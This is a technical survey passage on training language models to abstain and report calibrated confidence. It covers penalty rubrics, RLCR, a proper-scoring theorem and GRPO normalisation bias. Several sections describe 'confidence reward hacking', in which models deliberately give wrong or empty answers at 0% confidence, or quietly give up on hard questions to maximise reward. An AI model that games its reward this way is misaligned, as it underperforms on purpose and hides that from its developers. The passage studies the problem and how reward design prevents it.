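When t = 0.75, abstaining earns 0.75 points in the first version, and an error carries a penalty of 3 points in the second. A model that gives its answer a 0.6 chance of being right should abstain, because the expected score for answering is 0.6 in the first version, below the 0.75 for abstaining, and −0.6 in the second, below the 0 for abstaining. If the chance is 0.9, the model should answer, because the expected scores rise to 0.9 and 0.6.

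Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that language model benchmarks state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They also propose that the leading benchmarks adopt these penalties instead of leaving them to specialised hallucination tests.

### What stating the rubric changed

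Kalai and colleagues tested the first proposal on SimpleQA with four frontier models and thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, to see whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, the model answered twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The table gives average scores without and with this safeguard, for penalties of 0 and 1 (thresholds of 0 and 0.5).

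| Model | Unstated, penalty 0 | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, penalty 0 | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt didn't mention the scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the rubric, the safeguard improved every model's score at all four thresholds. But the gain at a penalty of 0 came from a different procedure. There the model was told always to guess, so it chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the rubric lets a system switch between the two procedures, but abstaining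 still forfeits possible credit when only accuracy counts.

Stating the rubric helped even without the safeguard. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more at higher thresholds, with one exception.

The four models without the safeguard abstained far too rarely. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, so fewer than 75% of their answers were right at the first threshold and fewer than 90% at the second. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models may also have estimated their accuracy well but still given answers they rated as doubtful. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

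Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found an even weaker response when they told 11 frontier models about penalties of up to 100 points per error on school mathematics, medical questions and GPQA. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The questions may explain part of the difference from SimpleQA, since an unfamiliar name could be easier for a model to detect than a mistake in its own reasoning.

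### Where a threshold falls short

Whether a model answers or abstains at a given threshold shows only whether its belief is above or below that threshold. At t = 0.75, a model with a belief of 0.76 should answer, as should one with a belief of 0.99, and nothing stops either from adding "100% sure". Asking the same question at several thresholds narrows the range. A model that answers at 0.75 and abstains at 0.9 presumably has a belief between the two, but this assumes that it follows the rubric, and the frontier models followed it only loosely.

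A model can't determine how confident it should be before answering if the prompt doesn't state the penalty for errors. A model that is 60% confident should answer if an error loses 1 point and abstain if it loses 3. The earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), notes that when the threshold is hidden, no single model will generally be best unless it is always right.

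Without a stated rubric, models set very different thresholds for answering. Epoch AI, an independent research group, runs *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question test that used to pose questions without instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test", and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The scores are now a fairer comparison of what models know, but the new rubric sets the threshold for answering at zero, so the test no longer gives credit for knowing when to abstain.

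Other evaluators penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, publishes both accuracy and an index that penalizes errors for its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but scored 20 on the index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33.

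Any one penalty suits some uses better than others. An invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and overstating the limit is worse than understating it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstain ignores these differences and leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess". They also concede that hidden rubrics have an advantage, because real users rarely state a threshold, so a test with bare questions is closer to ordinary use. A model that does well when told the stakes may still misjudge them when it must infer them from the request.

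### Training with a penalty for errors

*TruthRL* gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, and abstention no longer disappeared during training. *TIAR* (2026) objects that this reward fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5, however difficult the questions are. But the threshold should depend on how harmful an error is, and even a fixed threshold leads to more abstention on harder questions, because the model's confidence falls below it more often.

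Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on hard math problems for each penalty value they tested. The last two columns of the table below score the published results with penalties of 1 and 10, in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
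| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

The small penalty nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by one per hundred questions. The large one removed about three right answers for each error it prevented, which is worthwhile only if an error loses more than about 3 points. Each of these copies scores best at its own penalty, but this held for only three of the five penalties in the experiment.

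Developers can combine such models by querying the most cautious one first and passing the question to the next whenever one abstains. With the four copies trained on penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1, this method answered 88.5% of questions correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, using an average of 1.5 queries per question. Adding the copy trained without a penalty raised correct answers to 90.0% but also raised incorrect answers to 10.0%.

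Some critics of the incentive argument hold that hallucination follows from the design of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so changing the rewards alters only how it appears. In their view, only an external system that checks facts and blocks unsupported answers can eliminate it. OpenAI replies that hallucination isn't inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The mathematics results support a weaker version of that reply, since a penalty removed about three-quarters of the errors without any external check. But a penalty can't supply missing knowledge, and some confident errors remained.

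A penalty can also make a model abstain too much during training. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on everything. *KARL* reports the same collapse with a penalty of only 1, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its analysis of such failures as a caveat to error-penalised scoring. Training doesn't always reach the policy of answering whenever p > t, even though that policy may be the best one.

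Training one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states has been harder than training a separate model for each threshold. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried using one model, changing the stated penalty moved the abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Kalai and colleagues' wording with random thresholds. Their model did not adjust to the threshold and abstained too often even at t = 0. They had more success asking the model to report its confidence and averaging the reward over all thresholds, which makes the reward a proper scoring rule.

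He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the training algorithm, which discarded most of the information about the size of the penalty. After correcting this, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that did respond to the threshold stated in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention across eight benchmarks increased from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still below the 90% required at the highest threshold. With the matching penalty of 9, each answer would earn 0.81 − 9 × 0.19 = −0.9 points on average, so this model too would have done better at that threshold by always abstaining.

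## Choosing a score that rewards both the answer and the stated confidence

When the answer is fixed, a model gets its best expected Brier score by stating its confidence truthfully. During training, however, the model also chooses the answer, and it can improve its score by choosing a bad one. An honest attempt with probability p of being right, and confidence stated as p, scores −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.21 when p = 0.7. If the model is asked for the name of a television station and answers "banana" with 0% confidence, it scores 0, the best possible Brier score, because 0% is the correct confidence for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

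Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The failure is deliberate in the sense that the model gives a wrong answer when it could have given a better one.

Damani and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained for correctness, with 63% accuracy on HotpotQA, and continued training it on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and it was perfectly calibrated because those answers were all wrong. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier score and, separately, on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Neither version answered more than 0.03% of the questions correctly on any of four datasets.

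### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' remedy is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty, so a right answer with confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c²

= p² − (c − p)².

The best report is still c = p, and it earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Failing on purpose earns 0, which is less than any attempt with some chance of success would earn.

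However, the incentive to try is weak on hard questions. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. If the reward depended on correctness alone, each improvement would add 0.1.

To test RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Answering each question requires two passages, and they removed neither, one or both so that the model's chance of success varied widely. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then a number stating its confidence. They trained a second model on 15,000 mathematics problems from Big-Math. The table compares training for correctness alone with RLCR.

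| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Big-Math | Three mathematics datasets | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Big-Math | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.49 → 0.25 |

RLCR improved both discrimination and calibration, unlike the corrections to human-feedback reward models. Its calibration was much worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions, where expected calibration error (ECE) stayed above 0.2.

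A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right, did better than RLCR on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78. It did worse on the other five datasets, with an AUROC of 0.55. It also requires running a second large model.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its responses were less than half as long.

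RLCR can lower accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared it with correctness training on mathematics. Accuracy with RLCR was 0.6 and 2.0 percentage points lower for two Qwen models, and 7.4 points lower (52.1% versus 59.5%) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The weak incentive on hard questions may contribute to such losses.

### How much a right answer must be worth

RLCR gives just enough credit for a right answer to outweigh the Brier penalty. If the Brier term counts double, a truthful report earns

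p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p,

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. Deliberate failure still earns 0, so it pays on every question that the model is more likely than not to get wrong. If the log score replaces the Brier score, a truthful report earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and deliberate failure pays when p is below about 0.65.

The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt with a truthful report. Wherever it is negative, deliberate failure does better.

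| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + log | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition under which better answers earn at least as much as worse ones. Suppose a right answer earns λ, and the grader then subtracts a penalty set by a proper scoring rule, whether the answer is right or wrong. The condition is that, at every level of confidence, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than λ. Under the Brier score, this excess is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, where c is the stated confidence. The excess is largest at zero confidence, where it equals 1, so λ must be at least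 1, the value that RLCR uses.

A designer who wants a margin of safety can set λ higher. With λ = 2, an honest attempt with p = 0.1 earns 0.11 instead of 0.01, and the truthful report is still best.

No finite λ is enough for the log score, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. But a small weight on the log score can confine the problem to answers that are very unlikely to be right. Tan and colleagues used a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, so the problem is limited to answers with less than about a 1 in 75 chance of being right.

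### A test for any reward

In all these examples, the credit for a right answer is a fixed amount added to a scoring rule. Tan and colleagues went further and characterised every suitable pair of functions f(c), the reward for a right answer, and g(c), the reward for a wrong one. They require three properties:

- **Interpretability:** stating higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
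- **Proper scoring:** for every p, the truthful report c = p earns the highest expected reward.
- **Best effort:** the expected reward for a truthful report, p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), never falls as p rises.

Their theorem turns these properties into conditions that a designer can check with a little calculus. Provided that f and g have continuous derivatives, the reward has all three properties exactly when

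c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0 and f′(c) ≥ 0 for all c between 0 and 1,

and f(0) ≥ g(0).

Here f(0) and g(0) are the limits as confidence approaches 0. If f′(c) is also strictly positive throughout, no other report does as well as the truthful one, and a better answer always earns more.

A small increase in stated confidence changes the reward at the rate f′ if the answer is right and g′ if it is wrong. The equation requires these changes to cancel out on average when c = p, so the model gains nothing by moving slightly away from the truthful report.

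The condition at zero rules out deliberate failure. For truthful reports, the expected reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at that confidence. The first two conditions ensure that this difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so a designer only has to check it at zero.

RLCR only just passes the test, since f(0) and g(0) are both 0. The doubled Brier reward fails because, at zero confidence, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Rewarding correctness alone passes, but only in the weak sense, because the reported confidence doesn't affect the reward.

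The theorem also explains why a model may deliberately fail only some questions. If a reward meets the first two conditions but not the third, the best policy on each question is either full effort or certain failure, so a model can keep trying on easy questions and give up on hard ones. Tan and colleagues warn that developers may not notice, because overall accuracy can rise during training even as the model gives up on some questions.

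Language models usually state round numbers, which weakens the guarantee only slightly. If a reward has the first two properties, a model can always do best by stating either the closest available number above p or the closest one below it. Under RLCR, a model that can state only multiples of 10% should report 70% when p = 0.74.

### Deliberate failure in practice

Tan and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model with each reward on several datasets and tested it on questions of different difficulty. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed at random, sometimes including the ones needed for the answer. The other datasets in the table are collections of math problems. The reward in the last row satisfies the theorem but isn't a fixed bonus plus a standard score.

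| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% |
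| f = c, g = c + ln(1 − c) | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

On HotpotQA, doubling the Brier term cut the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this selective failure. The full log score did more damage, as expected from its higher threshold. Late in training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

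On DeepMath, the same two rewards made the model give up completely. Even with correctness training, it solved only about 40% to 50% of these problems, so its chance of solving many of them was probably below the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.65.

The results for BigMath are harder to explain. The model got less than a third of the hard problems right, yet doubling the Brier term hardly changed its accuracy. It may have nearly always solved some of these problems and nearly always missed the rest, in which case giving up on the ones it usually missed would barely lower its accuracy.

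Damani and colleagues' results also varied with the task. In an artificial task they built, the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and must predict the next draw. It may instead give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When the reward was correctness plus the log score, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time and had an accuracy of zero. When trained with RLCR, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02.

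However, when they trained on HotpotQA with the log score, they saw no sign of deliberate failure. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. Their test questions came with all the necessary passages, so the model could still have given up when passages were missing. They suggest that the model's size and the mix of questions affect whether the problem appears.

The reward in the last row of the table gives the model no incentive to fail, but training with it lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems by 20 percentage points. The theorem identifies the best policy under a reward but does not show whether training will find it.

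### Building a reward from abstention thresholds

A designer can reach the same family of rewards by starting from penalties for wrong answers. With a threshold of t, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t). The grader can ask the model for its confidence c and apply every threshold to it afterwards. The answer then counts as given at thresholds up to c and as an abstention at higher ones. If the designer gives each threshold a weight w(t), the total rewards are

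f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer and

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

A model with p = 0.7 gains on average from answering at thresholds below 0.7 and loses at those above it. Reporting 70% is best because the answer then counts as given at exactly the thresholds where answering raises its expected score. An answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0 if reported with 0% confidence, the same as abstaining at every threshold.

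Tan and colleagues prove that any continuous, non-negative weight gives a reward with the three properties, as long as f(c) stays finite. They also prove the converse, that every reward with those properties is such a weighted sum plus one constant for right answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones.

The weight determines which misreports are costly. Stating c when the truth is p lowers the expected reward by

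∫ w(t)·(t − p)/(1 − t) dt, taken from p to c,

so only the thresholds between the truth and the report matter. Suppose software sends every answer below 90% to a person for checking. Reporting 30% instead of 50% has no practical effect there, but reporting 95% instead of 85% lets an answer through unchecked. The designer can therefore put most of the weight near 0.9. Some weight should remain elsewhere, because reports that differ only across a range of zero weight earn the same reward.

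Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives RLCR. A constant weight of 1 gives the reward in the last row of the table above, which penalises confident errors more heavily. If p = 0.7, reporting 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under RLCR and by 0.13 under the constant weight.

Wu and colleagues also derive RLCR's reward from thresholds, but they weight every threshold equally. This works because they first adjust the rewards so that a right answer always earns 1, an error −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. The adjustment multiplies the stakes at threshold t by 2(1 − t), which is the weight that produces RLCR's reward. A designer who wants to weight all thresholds equally therefore has to choose a scale first.

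They also tried a weight concentrated near 0 and 1, which produces a log score. They cut off the thresholds at both ends, so right and wrong answers earn the same score at the lowest confidence. This removes the incentive to fail deliberately that the ordinary log score creates.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on competition mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. These are the results, using a smoothed version of ECE:

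| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Equal weights (RLCR's reward) | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Weights near 0 and 1 (clipped log) | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 |

On AIME, an easier set of competition problems, the equal weights gave better calibration. The clipped log score did more to raise the ratio of right to wrong answers when the model withheld its less confident answers. The two versions used different training algorithms, so the weights may not be the only reason for the difference.

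Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions, although the training data contained only mathematics. With equal weights, AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70. The model still answered only 6% of these questions correctly, and its smoothed ECE was 0.46, so its confidence was far too high.

Training with a single threshold gives the model less information about what to report. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with half a point for abstaining and then asked for its confidence. Its accuracy matched RLCR's at 62.1%, but its expected calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

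### Training the report separately from the answer

Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to keep the confidence reward from affecting the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2026), by Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, trains models with a clipped log score and no reward for correctness. If this score applied to the whole response, the model would do best by failing deliberately, because an honest attempt with p = 0.7 earns −0.61 on average under the log score, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with almost no confidence, earns almost 0. According to Damani and colleagues, the method can preserve accuracy by applying the reward only to the text about confidence.

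They tested the same idea with the Brier score, again starting from the correctness-trained model and training only the analysis and the stated confidence. Accuracy was 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The stated confidence was therefore roughly right on average but gave little help in finding errors.

Damani and colleagues offer two possible reasons. After training for correctness, the model's responses may have varied too little for it to learn from them, and learning to answer and to judge answers at the same time may help with both. With separate training, however, the designer doesn't have to balance the confidence reward against the reward for correctness.

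### Confidence in several answers or steps

A single confidence report leaves out the alternatives, and a doctor may want three possible diagnoses, each with its own probability. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to this case in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. The model lists K different answers with a confidence for each. It earns 1 point for every right answer, minus the average of the K Brier penalties.

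With three answers, each one contributes p − p(1 − p)/3 when its reported confidence is truthful. This score passes the test for deliberate failure by a wider margin than RLCR does, because its Brier penalty has only a third of the weight of correctness.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared it with a model trained by ordinary RLCR to give one answer. They sampled the single-answer model three times to get a comparable set of answers.

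| Task | Right answers per set | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing passages | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 0.13 → 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 0.53 → 0.37 |

The sets contained more correct answers, and the model used less than half as many words to produce them. But on medical diagnosis, the top answer was correct less often, so this training suits a reader who will consider the whole list.

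Calibration worsened on HotpotQA because the model tended to make its three confidence values add up to 100%. The right answer was among the three only about 27% of the time, so the total should usually have been much lower. Lower values would have earned more reward, but the model didn't try them enough during training to learn this.

Wu and colleagues used a similar approach for the steps of a solution. The model states its confidence in each step, but the answer key covers only the final answer. They therefore combined the confidence values into a single number, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest, and scored that number.

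A proper score rewards the model for reporting an honest combined confidence, but it doesn't determine the confidence in each step. For example, ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, as do nine steps at 100% and one at 11%. Using the lowest step confidence instead of the product gives the model a reason to identify the weakest step. On BeyondAIME, where GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct, AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the lowest value.

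### Rewards that look proper but aren't

The reward based on the absolute gap between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy isn't proper, and how far it distorts reports depends on the smoothing. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, and the grader compares its report with a target halfway between 0.7 and the outcome. The target is 0.85 if the answer is right (an outcome of 1) and 0.35 if it is wrong (an outcome of 0). The model minimizes the expected gap by reporting 85%, because with two possible targets, the best report is the more likely one.

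Squaring the gap solves the problem at any level of smoothing, because the best report is then the average target, 0.7. A reward based only on the gap still needs a term for correctness, since a model can leave no gap by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *REHEARSE*, describe a symmetric linear score as strictly proper, which is a mistake. For a question with k options, their score is c − 1/k if the answer is right and −(c − 1/k) if it is wrong. The expected score is

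(2p − 1)(c − 1/k),

which is linear in c, so the best report is an extreme one, as it is with a reward of +c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. With four options and p = 0.7, a truthful report earns 0.18 and a report of 99% earns 0.30.

The mistake had little effect in their experiments because they never trained a model on the score. Their models answered 50 multiple-choice questions, and later prompts included this history, with the score for each confidence report, the correct answer, and a note saying whether the model had been overconfident. ECE was only 0.011 lower on average with a log score than with the linear one. As a training reward, the linear score would push a model toward reporting 99% confidence in every answer more likely right than wrong.

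The log score that Fang and colleagues use as their main rule is proper and doesn't encourage deliberate failure. A right answer receives log₂(kc) and a wrong one receives log₂(k(1 − c)/(k − 1)). The lowest permitted report is 1/k, the chance of guessing correctly. Both formulas give 0 at that report, so the score passes Tan and colleagues' test over the permitted range. With four options and p = 0.7, an honest attempt scores 0.64 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer scores at most 0.

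A proper score can also stop being proper when a designer adds another term to it. Lee and Lee start from RLCR and ask for a second number, r, which is the model's confidence in its reasoning. They then subtract a multiple of (c − r)² when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. The second penalty pushes r below c, and the first then pulls c down toward r. If both multiples are 1, the best report is

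c = p / (1 + p(1 − p)),

or 58% when p = 0.7. For any positive multiples, the best report is below p unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong.

Models trained this way were nevertheless better calibrated than those trained with RLCR. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.18 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.29 to 0.25 for the Llama model, and accuracy was higher too. This may be because RLCR left the models overconfident, and an incentive to understate confidence partly offset that. A model that had fully learned to maximise this reward would be underconfident.

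## Checking that the training algorithm keeps the incentive intact

A model can become overconfident even when truthful reports earn the highest expected reward. The training algorithm uses only a few sampled responses to estimate how changing the parameters would change the expected reward. If that estimate is biased, training can end far from the reward's optimum. One step of GRPO, the group-based algorithm introduced at the start, is a known source of bias in confidence training.

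### One update, step by step

For each response, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.

Suppose a model forecasts an event whose probability is 0.7, and the reward is minus the Brier penalty. The four responses in a group report 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The table shows each report's advantage after GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. It also shows the average advantage over both outcomes, before and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

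| Report | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Subtracting the group's mean reward shifts every response's reward by the same amount, so the truthful report still scores highest on average. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that with G responses the expected value after subtraction is (G − 1)/G times the true advantage. The factor is below 1 because the group's mean includes the response's own reward, but it is the same for every report.

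Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes 90% the highest-scoring report. The standard deviation is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, so the division magnifies differences in reward about three times as much when the event happens. Overconfidence is penalized when the event doesn't happen, and those cases now count for less.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that such an update effectively rewards. With σ₁ and σ₀ for the two standard deviations, it is

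(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀),

which comes to 0.87 for this group.

The distortion grows as the reports move. When they cluster tightly around some value c, the condition c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0 from the previous section fixes the ratio σ₀/σ₁ at c/(1 − c). The effective odds are then

p/(1 − p) × c/(1 − c).

Reports clustered at a truthful 70% therefore drift toward 84%, then toward 93%, and so on up to the highest number the model can state. If p is below one half, they drift toward 0. The log score has the same problem as the Brier score, because the ratio is the same for every smooth proper score.

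*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The better response gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, as in the contest between two forecasters for a single prize.

In question answering, a group may contain both right and wrong answers, and most of the spread in rewards then comes from correctness. The distortion returns in groups where every answer is right, because the rewards differ so little. After the division, a difference of a few points in confidence counts as much as the difference between right and wrong does in a mixed group.

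The division also removes the effect of the size of the penalty for errors. In a group with three right answers and one wrong one, the right answers get +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, whether an error loses 1 point or 9. In the training by He and colleagues, this would have removed most of the information about the threshold stated in the prompt. Some of it remains only in groups that also contain an abstention.

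### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a "yes". A minimal model chose a number from 0.01 to 0.99 and received the log score as its reward. With standard GRPO, it learned to choose 0.99 for every category where the probability of a "yes" was above one half and 0.01 for every category where it was below.

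They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The outcomes came from laboratory experiments, and they tested the model on genes whose reduction it hadn't seen in training. They compared GRPO with RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other responses from each response's reward, and PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward.

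| Algorithm | ECE, artificial | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because a forecast that moves from 70% to 99% stays above 50%. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model that they trained to forecast news events. The division worsened both its Brier and its log scores, whichever of the two they used as the reward, and left accuracy about the same. With more than two outcomes, the division can in theory also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes, but in their runs it made forecasts too extreme.

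Dr. GRPO, a 2025 revision of GRPO, drops the division and a length adjustment that favoured long outputs. Ye and colleagues, He and colleagues, Tan and colleagues and *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also subtract only the mean. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* still divides, so a developer has to check the settings.

An unbiased formula can still give biased results if the developer selects which groups to use. Many training programs discard groups in which every answer gets the same reward, since the model learns nothing from them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the remaining groups give a biased estimate of how hard the questions are, and that dividing by the spread doesn't correct this. Suppose a model gets a kind of question right 10% of the time, and the program discards every group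 of eight whose answers are all right or all wrong. About 18% of the answers in the remaining groups are right, so a proper score would train the model to report 18%.

### When training stops short of the optimum

Even with an unbiased gradient, training rarely reinforces or discourages a confidence report that the model rarely samples. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the confidence reports were below 50%, and the models reported high confidence in wrong answers too.

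The expected push on a confidence value is the probability π that the model states it, times the difference between the expected reward for stating it and the model's average reward. Suppose that, on questions where 40% would be truthful, a model states 95% in 99 of every 100 responses and 40% in the other. The push toward 40% is then about one twenty-fifth of what it would be if the model stated each value half the time, and only 8% of groups of eight responses would contain a 40% report.

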